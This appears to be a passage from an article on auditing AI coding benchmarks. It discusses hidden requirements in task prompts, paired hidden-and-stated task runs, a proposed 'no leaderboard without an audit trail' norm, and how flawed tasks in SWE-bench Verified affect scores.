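These arguments mostly concern different kinds of requirement, so much of the dispute is about what a competent developer would do without being asked. Model behavior can't settle that question. *TestJack* attributes the failure to the prompt when most otherwise successful models miss an unstated requirement. This works well for arbitrary details, but if every model failed to protect the user's other files, the same rule would fault the prompt and hide a weakness that a realistic benchmark should expose. A better check would be to give the short prompt to several developers and keep the hidden requirement only if nearly all of them meet it.

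A benchmark can also run each task twice, once with a requirement hidden and once with it stated, as SWE-Gate does. GPT-5.5's working fixes met the requirement 54.6% of the time when it was hidden and 70.5% of the time when it was stated. A vague prompt can't explain the 29.5% of working fixes that broke the requirement even when the instructions stated it.

### Publishing the audit with the score

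Users of any benchmark need to know which defects remain. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, a leaderboard would publish how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did about leaked answers, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

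Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. In its announcement of GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called Expert-SWE but doesn't say what the tasks are or how anyone checked them.

If benchmark builders publish every hidden requirement, the next generation of models may train on the list. Builders could publish the requirements for public tasks and keep a private set for comparison, as Senior SWE-Bench's division into two halves would allow. If auditors select clean tasks by examining only the ones that models fail, they will tend to remove failures and leave weak tests in place, which raises the score on the clean tasks.

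The labels would still be valuable. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified but didn't identify them. A model that scores 80.9% on all 500 tasks could score from about 77% to 97% on the other 418, depending on how many of the flawed ones it passed.
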